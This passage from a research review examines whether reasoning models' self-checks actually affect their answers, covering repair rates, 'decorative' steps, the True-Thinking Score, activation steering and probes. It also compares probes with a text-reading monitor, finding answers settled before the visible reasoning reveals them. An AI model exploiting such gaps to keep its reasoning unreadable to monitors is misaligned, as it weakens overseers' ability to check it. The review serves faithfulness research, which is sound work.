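| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −3% | 2% | 13% | 38% | 8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2% | 2% | 17% | 29% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2% | 9% | 28% | 67% | 19% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 7% | 8% | 12% | 34% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 9% | 10% | 18% | 33% | 15% |
| Magistral-Small | 2% | 8% | 28% | 50% | 17% |
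| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 4% | 3% | 19% | 67% | 14% |

On the AIME problems, models rarely corrected a wrong first answer in the text that followed. On MATH-500, they seem to have corrected between a third and two thirds of their wrong first answers, so the later text did provide a useful check there.

The MATH-500 figures are shaky, though. Qwen3-8B's 67% comes from a gain of 5.2 points, or 26 questions. About 6% of the extracted candidates were faulty. If gpt-oss-120b mistook an intermediate value for the first answer in 6% of the traces, about 30 questions could appear repaired when the first answer was already right. The low AIME rates are more reliable because such mistakes would tend to inflate them.

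Kang and colleagues also tried ending Qwen3-8B's trace at the first candidate answer, which a small detector model identified as the trace was being written. This saved 29.9% of the tokens but reduced average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%, raising the error rate by about a quarter. They then added a classifier that read only the question and decided whether to stop at the first candidate or the third. This raised accuracy to 81.8% and reduced the token saving to 24.5%.

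The detector may have caused some of the loss. On AIME 2024, stopping early lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, although first answers were only 0.4 points less accurate than final ones in the main analysis. The detector probably cut off some traces before the model had reached an answer.

### Other estimates

In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared the first complete solution in a trace with the later ones. For five open models, later solutions fixed a wrong first solution about 5–8% of the time on AIME 2025 and 1–4% of the time on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The comparison left out cases in which the first and later solutions were both right, but those cases don't affect these rates. The AIME rates are similar to those from Kang and colleagues' data.

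The two teams disagree about how much the later text hurts accuracy. Jiang and colleagues found that on AIME 2025, models went from a right solution to a wrong one roughly two to four times as often as from a wrong one to a right one, and concluded that the later solutions do more harm than good. In Kang and colleagues' data, however, all eight models' final answers were more accurate than their first answers on the same problems.

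Jiang and colleagues' experiments also fit poorly with their conclusion. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 43.3% on AIME 2025. If the changes they counted had carried through to the final answers, about 52% of the model's first solutions would have been right, and stopping it at the first solution would have raised its score by about 8 points. When they stopped the model early, once its answer appeared stable, it scored 43.2%. Perhaps the model often wrote a wrong alternative but still gave its first answer as the final one.

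There are also some results for newer models. Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *AhaPro*, tested eleven models on 400 rebus puzzles, in which the arrangement of pictures and characters stands for a word or phrase. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3. For traces in which a model clearly favoured one answer before reasoning further, the team counted repairs and losses separately:

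| Model | Wrong first answers repaired | Right first answers lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 68 (6%) | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 216 (6%) | 2 of 37 (5%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4 of 100 (4%) | 3 of 73 (4%) |
| Kimi K3 | 18 of 153 (12%) | 9 of 169 (5%) |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 20 of 203 (10%) | 4 of 94 (4%) |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 23 of 101 (23%) | 6 of 101 (6%) |
| All eleven models | 115 of 1,560 (7%) | 33 of 744 (4%) |

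Both Qwen models got the same 68 puzzles wrong at first. Qwen 3.8 Max later corrected 10 of them and Qwen 3.7 Plus corrected four, so Qwen 3.8 Max's lead isn't just due to failing on easier puzzles. But these results may be weak evidence of how the models behave at full strength, because the team ran GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 with built-in reasoning switched off and analysed the step-by-step text the models wrote on request.

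Checking can also lead a model to abandon a right answer. In *ELAIPBENCH*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions about AI research papers and examined a random sample of wrong answers by hand. In over half of these cases, the model had first reached the right answer and then reasoned its way to a wrong one. The sample doesn't show whether checking did more harm than good, because it excluded cases where checking had corrected a mistake.

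### Noticing an error without fixing it

A model that notices an error may still fail to fix it, so the repair rate is usually lower than the detection rate.

Guo, Qin and colleagues tried to separate the two by labelling the points where a model explicitly noted a conflict, such as a clue that didn't fit its answer. Qwen 3.7 Plus noted a conflict in 78% of its traces, but later improved its reasoning in only 48% of those. Across the eleven models, the reasoning didn't improve after a noted conflict in between a third and two thirds of such traces.

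For 60 puzzles on which Qwen 3.7 Plus had noted a conflict but held a wrong answer, the team also removed the model's earlier reasoning and let it continue from the picture and a summary of the evidence. It kept the wrong answer 25% of the time, down from 57% with the reasoning in place, and corrected it 18% of the time, up from 10%. Without its earlier reasoning, the model gave up the wrong answer far more often but usually replaced it with another wrong one.

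Models also seem to be worse at correcting their own errors than someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tests models on known errors, presented either as the model's own work or as someone else's. It reports an average "blind spot" of 64.5% for errors in a model's own output. Adding a word such as "Wait" after the error made corrections more likely, so a model that leaves a wrong answer unchanged may still be able to recognise the error.

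### Why reflective traces are useful for training

Kang and colleagues investigated why training on reflective traces works so well if reflection fixes so few answers. They took traces from Qwen3-8B in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They made six training sets with different amounts of reflection by cutting each trace at its first candidate answer, its second, and so on up to its sixth, and having Qwen3-8B write a final answer from there. They then trimmed each set to 28 million tokens. The set with the least reflection covered 6,754 questions, and the set with the most covered 3,405.

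They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each set. The models trained on the most reflection were on average 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the least. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and correcting wrong first answers for only 0.3, although the models wrote an average of 5,636 more tokens of reflection per trace. When the training traces came from DeepSeek-R1 instead, corrections accounted for more of the gain, 1.15 of 3.8 points.

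Kang and colleagues suggest that training on reflective traces exposes a model to several ways of solving the same problem, which helps it get new problems right the first time. If so, a passage that changes nothing in the original trace can still help a model trained on it.

These traces contained plenty of confirmation, so they may not have been a good way to teach models to correct wrong answers. Kang and colleagues tested this more directly in a second experiment. For each of 6,000 problems, they had one trace in which Qwen3-8B corrected a wrong answer and another in which it only confirmed a right one. They varied the share of corrective traces in the training set from 0% to 100%. When a trained model's current candidate answer was wrong, its next one was right 3.6% to 5.9% of the time, with no sign that more corrective traces helped.

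That chance applies to a single reflection, so it is lower than the repair rate for a whole trace. With a 5% chance each time, four independent reflections would repair about 19% of wrong answers. Reflections probably aren't independent, though, because a model that misses an error once is likely to miss it again.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect to fine-tuning. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after this training. First answers improved by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution of reflection grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points. So a model whose traces become longer and more accurate during training hasn't necessarily become better at correcting its answers.

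### Corrections before the first answer

All the repair rates so far leave out errors that a model corrects before it states an answer. Suppose a model makes 50 errors, fixes 30 before stating an answer, and fixes two of the remaining 20 afterward. Its repair rate after the first answer is 10%, even though it fixed 32 of its 50 errors. The errors left in the first answer are also likely to be the kind that its checks are bad at catching.

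In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to classify every step in reasoning traces from four open models on AIME, AMC and MATH-500 problems. Often around a third of the steps were reflective. These were either rethinks, which consider a different strategy, or rechecks, which verify an earlier result. For Qwen3-8B, about 40–58% of the reflective steps were rechecks. Some 85–95% of rechecks confirmed the earlier result rather than correcting it. A human expert who labelled 1,000 reflective steps found a similar share, with 54 of 482 rechecks making a correction.

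The data don't show whether finding an error in one recheck out of nine is a good record, because GPT-5's instructions grouped rechecks that missed a real error, or introduced a new one, with those that correctly confirmed a right result. The record could be very good, since most intermediate results in a maths solution are right, or poor, if many errors went unnoticed.

The share of rechecks that find or fix an error also depends heavily on what one counts. In a separate collection of about 10,000 rechecks, Long and colleagues had GPT-5 label each one using the surrounding text, and dropped the unclear cases. About 30% of these rechecks found or fixed an error. They came from a different set of problems, but including the surrounding text may also have mattered, because a check can take several steps and reveal the error in only one of them.

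Corrections also vary in how much they help. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) estimates the chance of reaching the right answer before and after each self-correction in successful traces from a small R1-Distill model. Most corrections changed this chance only slightly and some lowered it, but a few raised it greatly. Counting corrections would weight them all equally.

A model can also recover from an error without visibly correcting it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment with errors inserted into traces for grade-school maths problems. R1 models explicitly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases. In 55–78% of cases, they left it in the trace and still gave the right final answer. Counts based on the text of a trace would miss these recoveries.

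### Removing the rechecks

Long and colleagues also tested what rechecks contribute by interrupting them. Whenever a small classifier detected the start of one, their software inserted a statement that the result needed no further checking. On average across five sets of maths problems, traces became 11–13% shorter, and accuracy fell by 1.4 points for Qwen3-8B, 1.7 for QwQ-32B and 2.5 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. So some of the rechecks, or at least the text in them, must have been useful.

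The team then interrupted only the rechecks that seemed unnecessary. For each new recheck, the software looked up the 30 most similar cases in the collection of 10,000 and interrupted only if more than 80% of them had found no error. Traces were still 8–9% shorter. Accuracy rose by about half a point for Qwen3-8B and QwQ-32B but fell by 0.9 points for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, found that models tended to give the opening word of a reflection, such as "Wait", a lower probability when the reflection merely affirmed what came before. This helps to identify passages the model can do without. Blocking "wait" only where its probability was low shortened the traces of five models by 8–19% with almost no loss of accuracy. So models don't seem to start reflections entirely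 at random.

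## Altering earlier steps to see whether a check is used

When a model solves a problem correctly and then writes a correct check, its answer is the same whether or not it used the check. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tell the two cases apart by changing the numbers in the steps before the check, leaving the check unchanged, and making the model answer immediately. In one of their examples, the model follows the check and still gives the right answer, while in another it ignores a correct check and gives a wrong answer.

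For the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, a researcher could change the lines of Euclid's algorithm so that they seem to give 23, but keep the check that 1071 is 21 × 51 and 462 is 21 × 22. If the model then answers 21, it has used the check. If it answers 23, the check had no effect, even though it was correct and contradicted the altered lines.

### Planted mistakes

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) planted mistakes in the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model. The chains of reasoning were short, usually three to six sentences. A second model rewrote one sentence so that it contained a mistake, and the first model wrote the rest of the reasoning from there and chose an answer. In one question, 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of all people own at least four. The second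 model changed 24% to 20%. The first model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67%.

The effect depended heavily on the task. Roughly half of the mistakes changed the answer on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but only about 7% did on an easy set of grade-school science questions. The model had little need for what it wrote on the science questions, because it got 96% of them right with or without reasoning. On AQuA, reasoning raised its accuracy from 28% to 43%.

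In this design, the model keeps writing after the mistake, so an unchanged answer may mean either that it ignored its reasoning or that it noticed the mistake and corrected it. The second possibility matters much more for today's reasoning models. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered correct reasoning traces from nine open models at points from 10% to 90% of the way through, then let each model continue eight times. Most of the models nearly always recovered. After a false claim about multiplying by 9, one wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the equation in the problem.

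About 15% of sentences in unaltered traces expressed doubt. The share rose sharply after errors or irrelevant text and only slightly after harmless changes, then returned to normal within about five sentences. We would expect this pattern if the models' checks detected errors more often than they raised false alarms. But a model may also react to an unfamiliar style. One model wrote "Wait" after a correct step that another model had supplied, then confirmed the step.

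When von Recum and colleagues reworded everything the model had written so far, the share of sentences expressing doubt fell to about 7%, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other change. They conclude that expressing doubt helps models recover. But adding the word "Wait" right after a wrong step seems to do little. It raised the share of logic questions on which most continuations succeeded by less than one percentage point, although the models already recovered so often that there was little room for improvement. Visible doubt is not always necessary either, since the R1 models in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* often recovered without visibly correcting the error.

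These experiments test whether a model can recover in any way, so they can't show whether it used a particular check. Zhao and colleagues make the model answer immediately after the step in question, which keeps it from repairing the damage in later text.

### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao and colleagues treat each sentence as a step and give it a True-Thinking Score (TTS). They prepare four versions of the trace up to that step, in which the earlier steps and the step itself are each either intact or altered. To alter a step, they randomly shift its numbers by up to 3 in either direction. If the step being scored has no numbers, they delete it. They then add "The final result is" to each version and record the probability the model assigns to the answer it gives after its full, unaltered trace.

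Let $P(c,x)$ be that probability, where $c$ is 1 if the earlier steps are intact and 0 if they are altered, and $x$ is the same for the step itself. The score is

$$\text{TTS}=\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|P(1,1)-P(1,0)\big|+\big|P(0,1)-P(0,0)\big|\Big)$$

The first difference measures necessity, or how much the answer depends on the step when the earlier steps are intact. The second measures sufficiency, or how far the step can lead the model to the answer when the earlier steps support a different one.

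With invented probabilities, a check that the model uses and one that it ignores might look like this:

| Earlier steps | Check | Probability, used check | Probability, ignored check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | Intact | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Intact | Altered | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Altered | Intact | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Altered | Altered | 0.10 | 0.12 |

For the used check, necessity is 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02 and sufficiency is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60, so the score, their average, is 0.31. The ignored check scores 0. If the researchers had altered only the check, the two would have differed by only 0.02, which they could easily have missed.

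The formula uses absolute values, so a step that pushes the model away from its final answer counts as much as one that supports it. The final answer may also be wrong. The score therefore measures how much a step influences the answer, whether or not the influence is good.

### How many steps are decorative

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it has almost no measured effect on the answer, which for most of their counts means a score of 0.005 or less. In the 2026 revision of their paper, nearly 60% of the steps that Qwen3.6-35B wrote on MATH problems were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models generally had a smaller share of decorative steps, but Kimi-K2.6, with about a trillion parameters, had a larger share than the much smaller Nemotron3-Super.

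The researchers sorted the low-scoring steps by their wording and symbols. Most were intermediate calculations, and the others included restatements, definitions of variables, alternative routes and checks. Calculations may be the majority only because maths traces contain a lot of them.

In one decorative check, a model has found that the side of an octagon is $10\sqrt{2}-10$, or about 4.14 inches. It then writes "Wait, but let me compute", recalculates the value with more digits of $\sqrt{2}$, and gets 4.1421356, which rounds to the same answer. Every sentence of this check scored below 0.005. The arithmetic is correct and might have exposed a rounding error, but it would not have exposed a mistake in the equation that produced $10\sqrt{2}-10$.

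Such cases were a minority of the checks in the two models for which the researchers reported separate figures. In a post about the original 2025 version, Zhao, Sun and colleagues wrote that around 12% of self-verification steps from a Qwen-2.5 model and 21% of those from a Nemotron model scored below 0.005. So most of the checking sentences had some measurable effect, though perhaps often a small one. Across all kinds of steps on AIME problems, the Qwen model's average score was only about 0.03, and 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

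### Removing the low-scoring steps

If the scores are meaningful, a model should be able to do without the lowest-scoring steps. Zhao and colleagues deleted steps from finished traces and had the model answer from what was left. Nemotron3-Super's accuracy on MATH mostly held up until they had deleted half of the steps, starting with the lowest-scoring, but it fell quickly when they started with the highest-scoring.

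This shows that the score can find steps that matter to the answer, but it is a fairly easy test. A finished trace usually states the answer, and the model can copy it without the steps that led to it. Some of the deleted steps may have been essential when the model first worked out the problem.

Getting a model to write shorter traces itself is harder. The researchers fine-tuned Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 traces from which they had cut the lower-scoring half of the steps. On new MATH problems, its average trace fell by a third, from 732 tokens to 488, and accuracy stayed at 88%. (The paper's text gives this as a 66% reduction, but about 67% of the tokens remained.) On GSM8K, traces fell from 349 tokens to 279 and accuracy rose from 76% to 87%. Training the model instead on its own concise solutions shortened the MATH traces almost as much, to 496 tokens, but accuracy fell to 79%.

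A model can learn to leave out much of what it normally writes without losing accuracy, at least on problems that need only a few hundred tokens. The results don't separate checks from other steps, so we can't tell how many useful checks the model kept.

### Making a model use a check it had ignored

An ignored check may still contain everything the model needs. To test this, Zhao and colleagues looked for a pattern in the model's activations that occurs when it uses a step. They averaged the activations at the end of steps that scored at least 0.9 and subtracted the average for steps that scored zero. Adding this difference to the activations at a chosen layer, a technique called steering, should make the model more likely to use a step, and subtracting it should make the model less likely to use one.

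They first tried this on cases where the model had ignored altered numbers in a step and still answered correctly. With steering at the best layer, the model followed the error in 14% to 60% of cases, depending on the model and the problems. Adding a random pattern of the same size did this in only 2% to 22% of cases. The steering pattern came from one set of competition problems but also worked on two others.

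The researchers then tested decorative checks, using cases in which they had altered the earlier steps and the check that followed was correct, but the model still answered wrongly. Steering the model at the check's tokens restored the right answer in up to about 51% of these cases. The model could therefore often get the right answer from the check once the researchers changed how it processed the check's text.

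Some of the 51% may be due to chance, because every case started with a wrong answer, so any disturbance could only help, and the researchers report the result for the best layer. In another test that started with wrong answers, random numbers alone corrected 21% to 77% of them. But chance corrections were probably easier in that test, because it disturbed the misleading step itself instead of a correct check.

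### Which sentences change the outcome

Forced answering misses how a sentence affects the reasoning that comes after it. A sentence like "Let me try converting to decimal" barely changes the answer the model would give right away, but it may determine everything the model writes next. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured this longer-term effect in 20 traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, ten correct and ten incorrect, on ten hard MATH problems. For every sentence, they had the model continue 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. From the second group, they kept only the continuations whose first sentence differed in meaning from the original, and they compared the final answers of these with those of the first group.

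One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five base-16 digits make 5 × 4 = 20 binary digits, which is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. In its thirteenth sentence, the model starts converting the number to decimal, and its chance of reaching the right answer, 19, rises sharply. Forced answering shows no jump there because the model has not done the conversion yet. Later, the model notices that 19 conflicts with 20, rechecks its arithmetic and finds the reason for the difference.

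Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences that set out a plan, or that expressed doubt and backtracked, changed the outcome most. Sentences they labelled as self-checking had less effect. They included only sentences written before the answer had settled, so checks made after that point can't explain the smaller effect.

The labels may explain part of it. The example for the doubt category is "Wait, I made a mistake earlier", while the example for self-checking recalculates an area and ends with "Correct." If other sentences were labeled the same way, checks that found a problem were often labeled as doubt, and checks that passed were often labeled as self-checking. We would expect passed checks to change little, even when they work.

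A model draws on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. Some parts of the network focus their attention on a few earlier sentences, and self-checking sentences were among those that received the most. Later text therefore seems to draw on the checks, even if replacing one rarely changes the answer.

A check can influence the rest of a trace and still miss the error because it examines the wrong count. In one of the wrong traces, the model counts how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers from 1 to 488. It counts 48 fours in the units place, where there are 49, and gets 89 instead of 90. Near the end, it writes that it will recheck the hundreds place "just to be thorough", but it had counted that place correctly. That sentence made the model 41 percentage points more likely to close with a statement like the one it gave.

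Du, Hoyle and colleagues used a similar method in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) and found that a reader can hardly tell influential checks from others. They give two example sentences from one trace on a geometry problem. In the first, the model suspects an error in the problem setup, and its chance of reaching its final answer does not change. In the second, it suspects an error in the coordinates of point A, where it had got a sign wrong, and the chance rises from about 52% to about 94%.

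They counted a sentence or short paragraph as consequential if it very probably changed this chance by more than 10 percentage points. Such steps were fairly rare. With its thinking mode off, the small model Qwen3-1.7B seldom wrote checks or expressions of doubt, but in right answers these steps were consequential more often than other kinds. With thinking mode on, calculations and expressions of doubt were most often consequential. Language models asked to pick out the consequential steps from the traces did better than a simple baseline but fell far short of what was possible. A model that Du and colleagues trained for the task did reasonably well on wrong answers but poorly on right ones.

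### Redundant steps

If two steps each support the same answer, removing either one changes nothing, so both look unnecessary. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence at a time and found an extreme case in Kimi-K2.5. On GSM8K, the model got 96% of answers right with reasoning and 2% without it, yet deleting a sentence changed its answer only about 1% of the time. The 2% looks suspiciously low, since Baherwani and colleagues found that the same model could do 92% of four-digit multiplications without reasoning. But even if reasoning helps less than these scores suggest, the result shows why deleting single sentences can't establish that a trace is useless.

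The altered-context condition is meant to address this problem. A check is often a second route to an answer that the earlier steps already support, and altering those steps removes the first route. If the model uses the check, the check's sufficiency should be high in this condition. Zhao and colleagues also found that this second measurement improved their steering. Steering made the model follow a previously ignored error in 38% of MATH cases when they selected steps by the full score, compared with 10% when they selected steps by necessity alone.

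Altering the earlier steps works only if they no longer reveal the answer. Another of the paper's decorative checks concerns a trigonometric expression that simplifies to $\cot x$. The earlier steps already state this result, and it contains no number to alter, so the model can still read the answer there. The check's tiny score is therefore little evidence of whether the model would use the check if it needed to.

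A model may also be able to answer correctly without its reasoning, in which case every step will seem to have no effect on the answer in either condition. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), which examines when a model's answer settles, avoids this problem by excluding questions that the model answers correctly with no reasoning.

### Checks that pass

A working check should change little when nothing is wrong, so its necessity will be close to zero and its score can hardly exceed 0.5, even if the model relies on the check completely whenever there is an error. Altering the earlier steps also partly addresses this objection, because it creates the kind of error that a check is supposed to catch.

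However, the experiment keeps the check that the model wrote when the earlier steps were right. It therefore tests whether the model will use a correct check against faulty work, but not whether the model would have written a correct check if its work had been faulty. In the Euclid example, the assurance that the model had applied the algorithm carefully would have confirmed any answer. It could still score highly because the model might copy the 21 from it.

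A high score is therefore not enough to identify a working check. Low scores are more informative, but they can also mislead. The model has to answer straight after each sentence, so the first sentence of a long check may score close to zero because the check's result comes later. And when the researchers alter all of the earlier steps, one correct sentence has to outweigh many wrong ones, which is harder than outweighing a single mistake.

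### Unnatural text and the cut-off

Random changes to numbers can produce text that the model would never write. In the trigonometric example, an altered line contains $4/(\cos x\sin x)$ where the original has $1/(\cos x\sin x)$. A capable model may recognise this as a mistake and disregard it. The step would then get a low score because the model spotted the error, not because it ignored the original step.

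Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Branches* that this kind of problem can be serious. In tasks where a model had to decide what to do, sentences written by hand or copied from other traces had almost no effect on the decision. Sentences with the same kind of meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects. The problem may be smaller in maths, where 9% of handwritten sentences left the next few words unaffected, compared with 14% and 25% in two decision tasks. The altered-context condition doesn't solve this problem and probably makes it worse, because it adds more altered text.

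It also can't justify the cut-off of 0.005. Zhao and colleagues built their steering pattern from steps in different score ranges, and patterns built from steps below 0.03 had almost no effect. A cut-off of 0.03 would count even more steps as decorative. But several steps that each change the probability by less than a percentage point could matter together. The 60% for Qwen3.6-35B therefore depends partly on the cut-off the researchers chose. The pruning test avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores.

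## Reading the model's activations: when is the answer settled?

Altering a trace can show whether a model uses a step, but the altered text may be unlike anything the model would write itself. Several studies from 2026 leave the text unchanged and use probes, forced answering or both to look for the point at which the answer is settled.

Checks written after the answer is settled don't change it, but they may still be real, because a working check leaves a correct answer unchanged. The timing can show whether the model could already have answered when it wrote a passage that sounds undecided.

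### Three ways to predict the final answer

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux has exam questions from 57 subjects, many of which mainly require recall. The science questions in GPQA-Diamond are harder and usually need several steps. At many points in each trace, the researchers predicted which option the model would eventually choose, whether or not it was right. They did this in three ways:

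- **Probe:** The probe took in all the tokens so far, gave some more weight than others, and assigned a probability to each option.
- **Forced answering:** The model had to choose an option at once.
- **Monitor:** A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and predicted the choice. Its instructions were not to solve the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the text showed no clear preference.

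On MMLU-Redux, the best probe for R1 predicted the model's final choice 88% of the time, averaged over all positions in a trace. A simpler probe that used only one token's activations was right 32% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. The answer therefore seems to be readable from certain tokens but not from every token.

A probe given the whole trace might compute some answers itself instead of reading them from the model. To rule this out, the team trained another probe on random labels, which did no better than chance. This is a weak control, because nothing trained on random labels could predict real answers to new questions. Forced answering is better evidence because it uses only the model, and on MMLU-Redux it also predicted the final choice well from the beginning.

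### The performativity rate

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were far ahead of the monitor early in the trace, but the monitor later caught up. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing without revealing this. Goodfire, the research company where most of the team works, adds in its summary, *Reasoning Theater*, that the word does not imply deception.

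To put a number on the difference, the researchers compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose over the trace:

$$\text{performativity rate}=\big|s_{\text{probe}}-s_{\text{monitor}}\big|$$

Here $s$ is the slope of the accuracy curve, smoothed and averaged over segments that each cover 5% of the trace. They also calculated the rate using forced answering instead of the probe.

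Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 97% over a trace, while the monitor's rises from 40% to 95%. If the trace has a length of 1, the average slopes are 0.12 and 0.55, and the rate is the difference between them, 0.43. If the probe instead rises from 40% to 90% and the monitor from 20% to 70%, the rate is zero, although the probe is 20 points ahead throughout. A rate near zero therefore means that the two accuracies rise at about the same average pace, but the probe may still detect information that the monitor can't get from the text.

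| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

R1's rate differs greatly between easy and hard questions. The difference is much smaller for gpt-oss-120b, whose rate on the hard questions is about half its rate on the easy ones. The probes were trained only on MMLU-Redux, and gpt-oss-120b's probe predicted just 51% of final choices on GPQA-Diamond. But forced answering, which needs no training, gave a similar rate, so a poor probe doesn't explain the result.

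Probes could decode smaller models' answers only later in the trace. On MMLU-Redux, the average accuracy of the best probe was 55% for the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, 73% for the 32-billion-parameter one and 88% for R1 itself. This fits the idea that difficulty depends on the model and that a model relies more on its trace when it can't recall the answer.

In one trace, R1 answered a multiple-choice question about what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe gave one option a probability of more than 90% before the trace began. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading stayed the same.

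Some of the gap on easy questions is unavoidable, though. At the start of a trace there is no text for the monitor to read, so it has to reply "N/A" even if the model could answer at once. A person who knows the answer to an exam question but sets out the case for each option first would also get a high performativity rate. Nor does the rate measure whether the passage about each option would have exposed a wrong choice. (OpenAI reported in December 2025 that longer traces are generally easier for a monitor to read, but a readable trace is not necessarily a checked one.)

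### Backtracking and confidence

If models wrote "Wait" and "Actually" only out of habit, these words would appear just as often when the model was sure of its answer throughout. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor mark every step in which the model backtracked, had a sudden realization or reconsidered something. They called a trace high-confidence if the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% from beginning to end. Of 522 R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, 215 met this threshold.

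| Model | Marked steps in high-confidence traces | Marked steps in other traces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.3% | 9.6% |

So expressions of doubt were about twice as frequent when the model was less sure. This is evidence against pure habit, but the paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that these passages occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. R1's overall rate was 3.8%, which implies that about 85% of the marked steps were in the less confident traces. Those traces also contained about 72% of all steps, so we would expect most of the marked steps to be there anyway. And a trace counts as less confident if the probe's reading falls to 89% even once, which is not a large shift.

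The marked steps in the high-confidence traces may also be real checks. A model with 95% confidence still has some reason to recheck its answer, and if the check confirms it, the probe's reading should barely change.

The researchers then asked whether reconsiderations in the text coincide with changes in the probe's reading. They counted a shift whenever the probability of the leading answer changed by 0.2 from one step to the next, and compared the ten steps after a shift with stretches that had none. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as likely after a shift. For gpt-oss-120b on the same questions, reconsiderations occurred in 59% of cases after a shift, compared with 35% otherwise. But on GPQA-Diamond, R1 showed no clear pattern, and gpt-oss-120b was less likely to reconsider after a shift. The results also changed a lot when the team used a different window or threshold.

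The evidence therefore links written doubt to uncertainty somewhere in the trace. It doesn't show that the model's answer changes at a given "Wait", or that the word causes the change.

### The commitment boundary

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* tries to locate a single point at which the answer settles. The study covers gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 on MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The researchers cut each trace after every sentence and forced an answer. If $p_i$ is the model's confidence after sentence $i$, and $p_0$ its confidence with no reasoning at all, then the commitment boundary $i^*$ is the sentence that brings the largest rise:

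$$i^*=\arg\max_{1\le i\le n}\,(p_i-p_{i-1})$$

where $n$ is the number of sentences in the trace.

Measurements show that answers settle suddenly, at least for gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500. This doesn't follow from the definition alone, since every trace has a largest rise. But in these traces the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, and confidence was mostly close to either its starting or final level. In all three models, confidence after the boundary stayed above the midpoint between those two levels.

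How early the answer settled depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4's answer often settled after only 13–23% of the tokens in its trace, while gpt-oss-20b's settled after 43–68%. At 13%, the remaining 87% of the reasoning came after the answer had settled.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, used a simpler rule: the answer is settled when the forced answer changes for the last time. They tested Qwen3-4B on maths, multiple-choice questions, search queries and the choice of a software tool. The answer changed in only 32% of cases, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change.

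Boppana and colleagues found that difficulty matters most, while *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* reports that model family has a stronger effect. The two results may be compatible, because the second study left out questions that a model could answer correctly without reasoning. That rule would have excluded many of the MMLU-Redux questions that made R1 look performative. The remaining questions would vary less in difficulty, which limits how much effect difficulty can have.

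Before the boundary, the models often held other answers for a while. gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 traces averaged 688 tokens when they included at least one confident but temporary guess, and 306 when they went straight to the final answer. A longer trace was thus partly a sign that the model had considered and dropped an answer. Separate attempts at the same problem also tended to produce the same temporary guesses, so an error in one attempt is likely to recur in another.

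### What the text after the boundary could have changed

The study calls the text after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. This follows partly from how the researchers found the boundary. If a late check corrected a wrong answer, the final answer would settle only then. The boundary would normally fall at that check, so the text after the boundary would hardly ever include a successful correction.

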